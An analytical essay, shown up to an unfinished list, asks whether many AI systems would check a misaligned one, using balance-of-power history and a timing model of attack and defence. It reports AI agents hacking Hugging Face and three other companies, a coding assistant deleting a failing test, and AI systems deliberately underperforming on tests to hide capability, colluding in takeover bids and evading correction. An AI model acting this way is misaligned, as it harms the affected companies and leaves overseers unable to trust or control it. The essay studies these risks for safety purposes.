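# Whether many AI agents would keep a misaligned one in check

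## The claim that many AI systems would keep any one in check

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. Such a system can appear without anyone wanting it, because developers cannot write human values into a machine directly. They train it on a simpler stand-in, such as an objective to maximise, a reward signal or a rule of behaviour, and the stand-in always leaves something out. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this shortfall the "specification gap" and expect part of it to remain despite developers' best efforts. The effort to close the gap is called alignment.

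Most misalignment is minor, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a coding assistant that deletes a test it could not pass. Researchers worry more about a very capable system making a bid for dominance, which is an attempt to gain power that no one else could reverse. A system could do this without malice, because money, computing capacity and influence help with almost any aim. Systems with different aims might therefore all have reason to collect them.

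Some researchers and technologists think that having many AI systems could itself be a protection. If the systems had different norms and interests, they argue, the others would stop any one that tried to dominate, much as states band together against a would-be conqueror. This would be a multipolar world, in which several AI systems, or groups of them, hold comparable power. In a unipolar world, one AI system, or one group that controls it, can overrule all others. The world is unipolar whether that system answers to nobody or obeys a dictator or a company board. Many supporters of a multipolar world fear a dictator who controls such a system at least as much as a system that nobody controls.

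### What has to be many

A population of agents is a group of AI systems that act in the same world at the same time, each able to take its own actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code. Counting them is hard because a company can run a million copies of one model, which is the trained program itself. Each running copy is an agent, but all the copies have the same owner and the same training, so they share any flaws the training introduced.

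A company can also run several different models side by side. That adds some variety, though the models probably share data, methods and staff, and one management can still switch them all off or point them all at the same target. An incident from July 2026 shows how little such agents may restrain one another. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, citing OpenAI's own incident report, says that about 700 of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. They ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one labelled "HPIM", and exchanged thousands of unauthorised messages to plan the attack. The group was multipolar by number of agents, but during the attack it behaved more like a single actor. The case doesn't show how agents from rival companies would have behaved, which is what supporters of a multipolar world care about.

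The claim depends on the systems having different makers, owners and norms. Separate makers make it less likely that one training error appears in every system. With separate owners, no single person can order every system to stand down. If the systems have different norms, or rules for judging whether conduct is acceptable, one may object to conduct that another would allow.

These differences do not always occur together. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. If a million people run the same download, the model has a million owners, but every copy has any flaw that was in the original. The pluralist design that Leibo and colleagues favour would also allow many specialised models to branch off from one general-purpose model, whose provider would keep basic safety limits in place while each community adjusted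 the rest. Norms and owners would then vary, but the models would share a foundation. This is not a great defect for their purpose, which is to make AI systems behave suitably in different communities. It may be a serious one if the systems are meant to stop one another, because a fault in the shared foundation could reach every branch.

### Disagreement without takeover

Andrew Critch and David Krueger described the multi-agent setting early, in their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). Much alignment research at the time was about one person or company giving tasks to one AI system. Critch and Krueger sorted the problems by the number of humans and AI systems involved, and urged researchers to prepare for the case with many of both. A method that makes one system obey one user does not determine what happens when many such pairs compete. Critch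 and Krueger argue for studying such cases, but they give no assurance that having many AI systems brings safety.

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind but writing in their own names, go further. They doubt an assumption that they find in much writing on alignment and call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Under this axiom, rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one correct set of values. Anyone who believes this will try to discover those values and build them into a machine. But education and time to think do not seem to resolve disagreements about what is fair, or about whether people have souls, and Leibo and colleagues propose to treat such disagreement as permanent.

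Yet people who disagree about nearly everything still live side by side. *Societal and technological progress* attributes this to conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. A losing party may accept a judge's ruling because it thinks the procedure is legitimate, because the police would enforce the ruling anyway, or out of self-interest. None of these reasons requires the parties to share values. The practical question for AI is therefore how different agents can live together. The paper assumes that some misalignment will remain and focuses on how to keep it from turning into violent instability.

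This leads Leibo and colleagues to expect power-seeking in any complex system with diverse members, human or artificial, and to suspect that nobody can eliminate it, whereas many safety researchers treat it as the fault to remove from an AI system. The danger, in their view, is that a single entity or tightly coupled coalition might succeed in concentrating overwhelming power and upset everything else. They would therefore put more effort into institutions that watch for such concentration and punish it, and less into perfecting the motives of any one system. Authority would be spread over several overlapping centres, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

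Critics can fairly say that the paper misdescribes its opponents. Many alignment researchers hold that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, and they want AI systems to respect human goals without assuming that reason alone would lead them to. Even if correct, this criticism does not undermine the paper's point about power, which does not depend on its point about convergence.

Enforcement is a harder problem. Courts can restrain people because no litigant is stronger than the state, but AI systems might be able to manipulate or simply ignore the feedback meant to correct them. Leibo and colleagues raise this problem themselves and answer that designers should build decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack. Such feedback would be very desirable, but they leave open how anyone would achieve it against systems more capable than the people who supervise them. They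 want institutions that somebody designs and maintains, and nowhere suggest that many AI systems, left alone, would settle into a safe arrangement.

The science writer Matt Ridley comes closer to suggesting exactly that. He told a London conference that people should call AI "them" rather than "it". According to the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he expects an ecosystem of AI species in which each occupies a niche and the others hold it in check. Viruses and great white sharks kill people, but neither has taken over the world, because competitors constrain them. Humans, however, did escape their competitors, within a fairly short stretch of evolutionary time, and now decide which other species keep their habitats. They escaped through intelligence, so the exception is especially relevant to AI. Ecology supports the idea that diverse populations usually restrain their members, but it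 doesn't guarantee that they would restrain a newcomer with a new kind of advantage.

### The fear of people who control AI

For many supporters, the strongest motive is the fear that a small group of people will use AI to take control of everyone else. This fear has little to do with misalignment, because the AI would be working just as the group intends.

In *Plural AI*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) traces this fear partly to his family. He came to the United States from Egypt at three and grew up with stories about life under a dictatorship. His father learned how much the government had lied only after he came to America and could read uncensored books. Naam cites the AI researcher Sébastien Krier, one of Leibo's co-authors, who remarked that people from totalitarian backgrounds often fear the concentration of power far more than its dispersion.

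By "plural AI", Naam means spreading AI capabilities to as many people as possible. He says that several companies with private models are much better than one laboratory, and that freely downloadable models improve matters further. He would also like the whole field to use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs, which is about the closest he comes to describing how one system would restrain another. Much of the rest of his case concerns people more than machines. He argues that if defenders everywhere have good tools, they can secure their own software against attack.

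In a July 2026 essay, Naam compares two visions of a safe future. In the first, the most trustworthy builders make one extremely powerful AI before anyone else does, and safety comes from the quality of its design. In the second, the plural vision, safety comes from wide access, decentralised systems and distributed checks and balances. He grants that the plural world will have accidents and malicious use, but argues that it avoids the over-concentration of power in one person, government or group, which he regards as the cause of some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He puts the burden of proof on supporters of the first vision, arguing that fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history.

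The historical half of this argument is hard to dispute, and few people who worry about misalignment would want to. But a new kind of danger has no history by definition, so its absence from the record tells us less than Naam suggests. He regards AI as an information technology, closer to the printing press than to nuclear weapons. The record of past information technologies would be a good guide if AI systems only ever did what their users wanted, but an AI agent, unlike a printing press, can act. The case for worry also no longer rests only on thought experiments. On July 30, six days after the date of Naam's essay, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had attacked the infrastructure of three companies after accidentally gaining internet access during a test, according to The Western Journal. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack followed in August. Neither incident came close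 to a takeover, but both involved real systems attacking real companies, so the burden of proof is less one-sided than it was.

Naam told his interviewers in *Plural AI* that he would give up his preference for plural AI if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". If one model could kill everyone before the others reacted, having many models would not protect anyone, and it might make things worse by making it more likely that someone builds the fatal one. Naam's confidence therefore depends on his estimate of how dangerous a single model can become. He and his opponents disagree more about that estimate than about the merits of pluralism, and the capabilities of new models could in principle change either side's mind.

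Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares the motive and distinguishes the two dangers more clearly than most. In posts from September 2026, again as reported by The Western Journal, he named losing control of the future to AI and, separately, a world with too much concentrated power. In February, he had told a summit in India that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*. A later report, The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, relays unnamed sources of The Information, who say he described to OpenAI's staff a future in which one developer builds an AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He called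 that outcome terrible. He also reportedly told the staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, so these are the views of someone with a large stake in the contest.

Altman supports having many AI systems, but he reportedly also wants an international body to oversee them eventually. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and have the power to audit laboratories before they release their systems.

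The argument from human power gives a good reason to prevent any company or government from holding the only powerful AI, but it does not show that many AIs would restrain a misaligned one among them. Someone could accept the argument's claims about dictators and still think that having many powerful AIs replaces a risk of tyranny with a risk of losing control altogether.

### A weak claim and a strong one

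People in this debate often make a modest claim and an ambitious one together. Evidence that would support the modest claim is far from enough to support the ambitious one.

The weak version of this claim is that a world with many AI systems is safer than a world with one. The strong version is that many systems make the world safe enough even if nobody solves alignment. Someone can accept the weak version and still think the situation is desperate, because many systems could be safer than one and still be far from safe enough.

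Altman seems to hold the weak claim. In an interview published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he told Stripe co-founder John Collison that he would prefer "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly cleverer mind. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the reasoning as being that society is robust because many people keep each other in check while also working together. Altman also said in the interview that confining and monitoring powerful models works only up to a point, and that eventually people need real confidence that the models are aligned and want humans to stay in control, so on this view plurality supplements alignment.

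Parekh himself goes further and comes very close to the strong claim. He argued in May 2024 that having many AIs was itself the safety feature, and that in a world of billions of AIs, any one of them would be as unlikely to take over as any one human. But he imagines every person having ten or more agents that negotiate for them. An agent that reliably acts on its owner's behalf is already aligned, so his comparison assumes much of what alignment research is trying to achieve.

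The safety researcher known as davidad takes a position between the two claims. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he expects both rogue AI and many aligned AIs to arrive, and he wants mathematical tools that the aligned systems can use to prove things. If he is right, aligned systems would restrain the rogue ones. This position is considerably easier to defend than the strong claim because it requires alignment to work for many systems, but not all of them.

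Some invented numbers show how far apart the claims are. Suppose that each of *n* AI systems independently has a probability *p* of making a bid for dominance, and that each bid succeeds with probability *q*. The chance that at least one bid succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 per cent, a single system whose bid nobody could stop gives a 5 per cent risk. With ten systems, the chance that at least one makes a bid rises to about 40 per cent. Ten are safer than one only if *q* is below about 10 per cent, which means that the others must defeat roughly nine bids in ten. Even the weak claim therefore does not hold automatically, because adding systems adds potential offenders as well as guards.

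The strong claim is much harder to satisfy. If nobody has solved alignment, *p* might be 50 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent with ten systems, the others would then have to defeat about 998 of every 1,000 bids. These figures are arbitrary, and both the 1 per cent target and the assumption of independence are open to challenge, but the strong claim would remain harder to satisfy under any plausible numbers. The formula also counts a failed bid as a safe outcome for people, which needs a separate argument.

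### The argument in four premises

Supporters of the strong claim seldom spell it out in steps. Written in full, it needs at least the following:

1. Several AI systems stay close enough in power to stop one another.
2. They do not all fail in the same way at the same time.
3. When one system makes a bid for dominance, the others oppose it instead of joining it.
4. Humans are among those whom the resulting balance protects.

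If all four premises hold, a misaligned system cannot take over, and people remain safe even though nobody has solved alignment. The first premise requires other systems to notice a takeover attempt in time to stop it. The second has to cover subtle failures as well as spectacular ones, because ten systems that all overlook the same kind of theft are no better at catching it than one.

The strong claim requires more of the third premise than the weak one does. If alignment is unsolved, the systems that are supposed to stop a takeover bid may be misaligned too, so nobody can count on their goodwill towards humans. They must oppose the bid because it threatens their own aims, and they must expect to gain more by opposing it than by sharing in the proceeds. Whether they would is unsettled. The mathematical results in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*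 (2026) cover one human authority facing one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. For several AGIs, the paper offers only a conjecture that peace probably requires that none of them stands to benefit from a takeover, because a single one that did could start a conflict and draw in the rest. One of two misaligned AGIs might even move against humans early to get ahead of the other. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to formalise interactions in which humans play AGIs against each other.

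The fourth premise gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks obvious in the case of human society. In Altman's picture, the people who keep each other in check are also the people protected by it. If AI systems restrain each other instead, the humans who need protection are no longer the ones doing the checking. Humans might then be affected by the balance of power but too weak to be part of it, and they become weaker as they hand more over to machines, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

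In a hypothetical country, five companies each run an AI system that manages part of the electricity supply. The systems, A to E, have different makers and trade electricity, money and computing time with one another. A's training has gone wrong, and it starts to buy generating plants under false names. If all four premises hold, B notices the purchases, C and D refuse to sell to A, E cuts off its computing time, and the attempt fails without homes losing electricity.

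The first premise fails if A has ten times the resources of the others combined. B still notices and C and D still refuse, but A outbids them, deprives them of computing time and finishes buying the plants. The second fails if the systems are equal again but all five makers used the same faulty training data. All five systems then start hoarding plants in the same week, and none objects because each regards the behaviour as normal. The third fails if B and C notice what A is doing, conclude that A will probably win, and offer to help in return for a share, which leaves D and E outnumbered three to two.

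In the last case, A makes its attempt and the other four defeat it. All five then agree on terms that none of them would gain by breaking. Each gets a guaranteed share of the country's electricity for its own purposes. The balance is stable and no system dominates, but the shares add up to the whole supply. The households had nothing to offer the systems or threaten them with, so no system has any reason to reserve electricity for them.

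## How states and firms restrain one another, and when they fail to

In the electricity example, systems B to E blocked A because its success would have left them worse off, not because a court had ordered them to. States have sometimes resisted a would-be conqueror for roughly the same reason. Supporters of a multipolar world usually have this comparison in mind, but they also talk about checks and balances, which come from constitutions, and competition, which comes from markets. These three mechanisms work in different ways and fail under different conditions.

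### A balance of power among states

A balance of power exists when no actor can dominate because the others can and would resist it, without any authority above them. David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power*, traced the practice to ancient Greece. After Athens had declined, he wrote, the Athenians kept siding with the weaker party in the struggle between Thebes and Sparta, supporting Thebes until its great victory at Leuctra and then immediately switching to Sparta. They claimed to be acting from generosity, but Hume attributed the switch to jealousy of the winner.

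Athens could be useful to Sparta without sharing its values. Much of the balance of power's appeal to people who expect AI systems to be misaligned is that it seems to require only self-interest. The best-known modern version of the theory was published in 1979 by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought it required only that no authority stand above the states and that the states wish to survive. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) quotes him to this effect and argues that the wish to survive is not enough.

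States can oppose the strongest among them (balancing) by building up their own strength, often by copying the leader's methods, or by forming an alliance. They can also join the strongest state (bandwagoning), either to share in the spoils or to avoid becoming its next victim. Or they can stay out of the conflict and hope that others will oppose the strongest state (buck-passing). Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count an alliance as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joins the strongest power against a hated neighbour is therefore bandwagoning, even if it regards the neighbour as the real threat.

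Suppose one of five states has 40 units of strength, the other four have 15 each, and allies' strengths add up. The four together outweigh the leader by 60 to 40, and if one stays neutral, the remaining three still lead by 45 to 40. If one joins the leader instead, the leader's side is ahead by 55 to 45, and the other three have more reason to join as well. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) compares a world where states join the stronger side to a machine of wheels within wheels, in which small local disruptions quickly grow into large ones. Where states join forces against the strongest instead, a disturbance provokes resistance and tends to die out.

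Waltz's two requirements leave out a good deal. For states to stop a bid for dominance, they also need the following:

- They can see the preparations and tell which state to fear.
- They have time to arm or to agree on an alliance.
- They can survive the first blow and still fight back.
- No state is already stronger than all the others combined.

Hume knew that states could fail to balance against a threat even when it was plain. Rome hardly hid its ambitions as it conquered its neighbours, yet it never met a general alliance against it. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral while Rome and Carthage fought for what Hume called universal empire, then joined Carthage on foolish terms once its general Hannibal was winning. The African king Massinissa helped Rome to satisfy his private passions, though Hume thought a simple treaty between him and Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa.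 Hume found only one ruler in Roman history who seemed to understand the balance of power, Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage because its fall would have left Rome with nobody to oppose it.

### Powers assigned by a constitution

In a system of checks and balances, rules give each part of a government the power to block or correct the others. James Madison defended this arrangement in *The Federalist 51* (1788), while Americans were debating their proposed constitution. He wanted the members of each branch to have both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others. A president, for example, needs some power to obstruct the legislature and must care enough about the office to use it. To keep these motives independent, Madison wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and no control over their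 salaries.

Madison expected the legislature to be naturally the strongest branch in a republic, so he proposed dividing it into chambers elected in different ways and strengthening the executive. A constitution can therefore be designed to correct an imbalance of power, whereas states that face a much stronger neighbour have to make up the difference with soldiers or allies.

Rules can also make preparations to take power visible. A legislature that wants to take power from the courts normally has to pass a law, and its opponents can read the bill and object before it passes. But this works only if the people who carry out decisions follow the rules. A veto will not stop a president whose soldiers obey him regardless. Madison regarded dependence on the people as the primary control on government, and checks between its branches as additional precautions.

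He also argued that even stronger individuals accept such limits, because they are uncertain enough about their own position to want a government that protects everyone. An AI system confident of remaining the strongest would not have this reason to accept them.

### Competition between firms

A firm that treats its customers badly may lose them to a rival, but only if a rival exists and the customers notice the bad treatment and can leave without great expense. This restraint is a side effect of competition, and the rival would probably like to be a monopolist itself. It covers mainly what customers care about, such as price and quality, and does little for people who live downstream of a factory and buy nothing from it.

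Courts and regulators do much to restrain firms. They enforce contracts, punish fraud and stop firms from destroying each other's property. Antitrust law forbids rivals to fix prices and limits what a dominant firm may do to keep others out. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil. Market competition as most people know it takes place under a legal system stronger than any of the competitors.

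Competition can reward lawbreaking where the law is weak. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will generally do better, so companies that use it gain ground and others copy them. Hendrycks presents this as a speculative story, but the same pressure exists in ordinary business wherever cheating is profitable and inspectors are rare.

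### How often balancing has worked

States with no authority above them are the closest precedent for AI systems that no human controls. Scholars long based their views of balancing almost entirely on modern Europe and the world system that grew out of it. Nine scholars tried to correct this in the article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and in the companion book that Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth edited.

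The book's eight case studies run from the Assyrian empire of the ninth century BCE to East Asia in the nineteenth century CE, and include the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas between 1400 and 1800. The researchers tested the predictions that international systems normally contain at least two great powers of comparable strength, and that states threatened with domination respond by forming alliances, strengthening themselves and copying the leader.

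Kaufman and colleagues tested whether one state came to dominate and whether other states tried to balance against it. The first test alone would have refuted balance-of-power theory, because one state repeatedly came to dominate in their cases. But the theory could still have been right about how states respond if they had tried to balance and something else had stopped them from succeeding. The researchers conclude that many accepted ideas about balancing do not hold outside Europe.

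They also give reasons to expect balancing to fail. An alliance that stops a conqueror protects every threatened state, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let others do the fighting. When several powers are rising, states may not know which one to oppose, and weakening one can help another. Reforms that would strengthen a state often hurt powerful people inside it, who block them. A clever conqueror can exploit these problems by offering some of its opponents a private deal.

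The eight cases can't show how likely balancing is to fail. Assyria, Rome and the Qin state in China are famous largely because they built empires, so any collection that includes them will contain many failures. The researchers partly addressed this problem by checking their conclusions against a larger dataset covering most of known international history. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, reaches a more qualified verdict in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* He thinks the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory but might allow a weak one, in which states face the pressures Waltz described but a balance need not result. For AI, this would mean that other systems might well oppose a misaligned one and still lose.

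### How Qin defeated its rivals

The Chinese case, which Hui describes, is especially useful because balancing worked there for more than three centuries before it failed. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped the southern state of Chu in 656 BCE, and the state of Jin stopped Chu again in 632. Later attempts by other states to dominate also failed.

Qin was one of the weaker great powers until 356 BCE, when it began a series of reforms. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, gave land to the registered male population, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Little of this was new, and Qin took much of it from its rival Wei, but Qin applied the ideas more thoroughly than any other state had. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those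 51.

The six states in Qin's way were Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. From the 330s BCE, some strategists urged the weaker states to unite, yet those states formed only eight alliances in response to Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise. The six states also attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were busy fighting.

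This was partly greed, since each state hoped to take land from its neighbours. But the states also struggled to tell whom to fear. For decades, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and Qin encouraged others to unite against Qi. An alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE. Qin became the unmistakable threat only after that, and by then wars with Qin and with one another had badly weakened most of the other states.

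Qin was also very good at breaking up alliances. In 312 BCE, when Chu and Qi were allied and both were stronger than Qin, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted but received only 6 *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice with poor plans, losing both times, and Qi did not intervene. In 247 BCE, an alliance under a single commander from Wei drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance ever replaced it.

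The rivals also couldn't simply copy Qin. They had tried some of the same reforms earlier, but a state that has lost its army and much of its land is in a poor position to reform. Qin made recovery harder by killing defeated soldiers in great numbers. By 257 BCE, it occupied about half the territory in the system and was stronger than the other six states combined. Hui thinks the outcome may still have been open until the alliance of 247 BCE fell apart. Qin conquered all six states between 230 and 221 BCE.

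For about a century, Qin was weaker than its rivals combined, its rivals knew about its armies, and its victims usually survived the first attack. The four conditions listed above make balancing possible but don't guarantee that states will do it. Each of Qin's rivals saw that it could gain more quickly by attacking a neighbour or taking a bribe.

### The answer from Europe

Defenders of the theory can point out that several rulers tried to conquer early modern Europe and none succeeded. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that Europe's great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to dominating the continent. They did not systematically oppose leading land powers that were weaker, or sea powers that posed a comparable threat to the wider world. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) finds that over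 the last five centuries, greater concentrations of power in the global maritime system led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

This is good evidence that balancing can work, but it covers only states resisting a very strong army on their own continent, which is narrower than Waltz's theory. An AI system that sold useful services and took nobody's land might look more like a sea power, and others could prefer to stay on good terms with it until it was too late to resist.

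Hui instead argues that Europe's would-be conquerors weakened themselves by hiring expensive mercenaries, borrowing money they could not repay and selling public offices to people who then pocketed the revenue. Hume had made a similar point about the Habsburgs. He thought their power, which rested on scattered lands and on gold and silver mines, was more likely to decay from within than to overthrow Europe's defences. Revolutionary France finally adopted national conscription and promotion by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to conquering Europe as Qin had conquered China. One reason he failed is that France's sudden changes alarmed everyone, whereas Qin's gradual improvements had not seemed very threatening for decades.

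If Hui is right, Europe was safe in good part because its most ambitious governments were incompetent. This is not reassuring for AI. Wu Jialin's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), supports a multipolar world but accepts that an AI system could avoid much of the waste and disloyalty common in large human organisations, because its parts would all share the same goals.

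### What differs for AI systems

Copying helps rivals restrain a leader before it bids for dominance, but probably helps the attacker once the bid has begun. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, which narrows the gap between their systems. Wu adds that rivals need to match a leader only enough to counteract its bid, which usually takes less time than building the means to dominate. But an AI system may also be able to copy itself. Qin needed officials to govern every place it conquered, and Napoleon struggled because the states he defeated had so little administration to take over. An AI system that seized a data centre could run more copies of itself there almost at once, so each success would make the next easier.

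Speed mostly makes balancing harder. Qin took 135 years to get from its first reforms to its final victory, whereas Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might one day modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour and pass through many generations in minutes. The defending systems would be fast too, but an alliance takes more steps than an attack, because its members have to notice the danger, believe one another and agree on a response. The defenders lose more time if their owners insist on approving each step and the attacker no longer seeks approval. The need for physical work limits this speed somewhat. Wu points out that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945. An attacker that needed new factories or power plants would give the others some warning.

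On the whole, concealment seems likely to hurt balancing. An AI system can hide its capability more easily than a state can hide an army, since it might perform badly on a test on purpose or keep some skills unused. Qin's rivals misjudged the danger even with its armies in plain view. Wu regards secrecy as a protection, because a leading system cannot disable competitors that it does not know exist. That is a fair point about surviving a first strike, but a secret competitor deters nobody and cannot easily join an alliance, and the system planning the attack can use secrecy too.

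Distance has protected many states, because an army weakens as it moves further from home. AI systems on connected computers have much less of this protection. Rival systems may also depend on the same kinds of chips or rent space in the same data centres, so a single attack could disable several of them before they could respond. On the other hand, whoever runs a shared data centre can act as an enforcer by cutting off a system that misbehaves, at least until the attacker takes control of the hardware.

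Human owners could do the same by withholding money, electricity or repairs. Wu relies on this dependence and estimates that a 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used more than 164,000 watts, while its human opponent used about 20. Machines that use so much power and need people to maintain them cannot easily escape human control, although this protection weakens as AI takes over the maintenance.

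Unlike states, which choose their own allies, an AI system may need its owner's permission to join a coalition. A rival can offer the owner money to refuse, much as Qin bribed officials at other courts. Waltz also assumed that states want to survive, but AI systems may not. A system that accepted being switched off would not resist a conqueror for its own sake. Its owner might still order it to resist, and the balance would then depend on the owners' interests as much as on the systems'.

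### Which mechanism each supporter relies on

Matt Ridley relies on the least organised kind of restraint, an ecosystem of AI species. Like states in a balance of power, species have no authority above them, but they compete for food and space instead of forming alliances against whichever of them is winning. His picture is therefore closer to market competition without courts.

Wu hopes for a balance of power in the strict sense, a stalemate in which no AI system can destroy or control the others. The safety researcher davidad also relies on a balance, but his defenders are aligned systems, which would have reason to protect people even when they would gain more by joining the rogue systems.

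Ramez Naam speaks of distributed checks and balances, but he says little about who would assign the powers. He mostly recommends competition between many developers and wide access to their models. His ideas about mutual checking and well-equipped defenders come closer to a balance. In Waltz's terms, the defenders would be building up their own strength.

Michael Parekh describes billions of personal agents, each negotiating for its owner. Together they would form something like a market, and they would need somebody to enforce their bargains and stop them from cheating, as any market does. Sam Altman also starts with many AI systems, but he reportedly favours an international auditor, which would add assigned powers of the kind Madison had in mind.

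Of these plans, the one by Joel Leibo and his co-authors relies most openly on assigned powers, so it most needs an enforcer that a very capable system could not ignore.

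## Whether AI systems would stay close enough in power to stop one another

Rivals can restrain a misaligned system only if its first attack leaves them able to fight. They can be less powerful than it is, but they must get their defences working before it strikes. So whether a gap in power is safe depends on how long an attack takes and how long defences take to prepare.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turns this race into a simple model. They posted it for comments, and it seems to have stayed a draft. The Center for AI Safety's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, from the fellowship during which they wrote it, lists it without a journal, next to another paper by the pair that did appear in one. The model is still useful because it separates quantities that people tend to lump together as a "lead".

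### The race between attack and defence

The model is about AI systems with broad abilities that seek power and can make and carry out plans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" for the period that begins when such a system comes into existence. It ends when the system is pursuing its goals autonomously and has become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. By an attack they mean any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Four lengths of time describe a contest between two systems:

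- Takeoff time is how long takeoff lasts.
- Lag time is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

Count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. Its attack arrives after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower's defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The leader therefore wins outright when

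takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time stands on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

attack < lag + defence

The result is the same whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years, as long as it takes the leader and the follower equally long. The inequality also favours the attacker. A follower that can prepare a defence exactly as fast as the leader can prepare an attack still loses, because it started later.

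Suppose the leading system needs 30 days to carry out an attack, the follower needs 20 days to prepare a defence, and the follower finishes takeoff 15 days after the leader. If the leader attacks as soon as it finishes takeoff, the follower's defence will be ready on day 35, which is 5 days too late, and only the leader will survive. If the lag is only 5 days, the defence will be ready on day 25 and both systems will survive.

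If both systems become ten times faster at fighting, so that an attack takes 3 days and a defence takes 2, but their makers are still 5 days apart, the attack arrives on day 3 and the defence isn't ready until day 7. The same lag that did no harm between the slower systems now lets the attacker win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply this arithmetic to slowing systems down, to argue for limiting the resources that AI systems can use. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the attacker wins by one unit of time. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer, the defender finishes with 24 units to spare. Slowing everything down helps only if attacks take longer than defences. If they don't, the attacker wins however small the lag is.

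Nobody knows these times, so the model has to use probabilities. Suppose the lag averages 10 days, attack time 30 and defence time 15, and each varies independently along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with standard deviations of 3, 5 and 4 days. The leader becomes the single winner if lag plus defence time exceeds attack time. Lag plus defence minus attack averages −5 days, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 days (the square root of 9 + 25 + 16), so the leader wins about 24 per cent of the time. If the average lag rises to 15 days, the leader's chance of winning is 50 per cent, and at 20 days it is 76 per cent.

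Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to get a rough answer without any curves. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. They imagine someone who expects the lag to be a matter of months and both attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

| Order of the three times, longest first | Probability | Does one system win? |
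|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The four cases in which the leader is certain to win add up to 92 per cent, which is a lower bound because the leader might also win in the other two. But the inputs only illustrate the method, and nearly all of the 92 per cent comes from assuming that the lag is longer than the attack. Someone who thought the leading systems were days apart would get a very different number from the same table. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards a single winner, but they call their case provisional, and it rests on general points about cybersecurity and competition between developers.

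### What changes when systems can choose

In its simplest form, the model rests on eight assumptions:

- There are only two systems.
- The leader never defends and the follower never attacks.
- Each of them acts as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- An attack always works against an unfinished defence and never works against a finished one.
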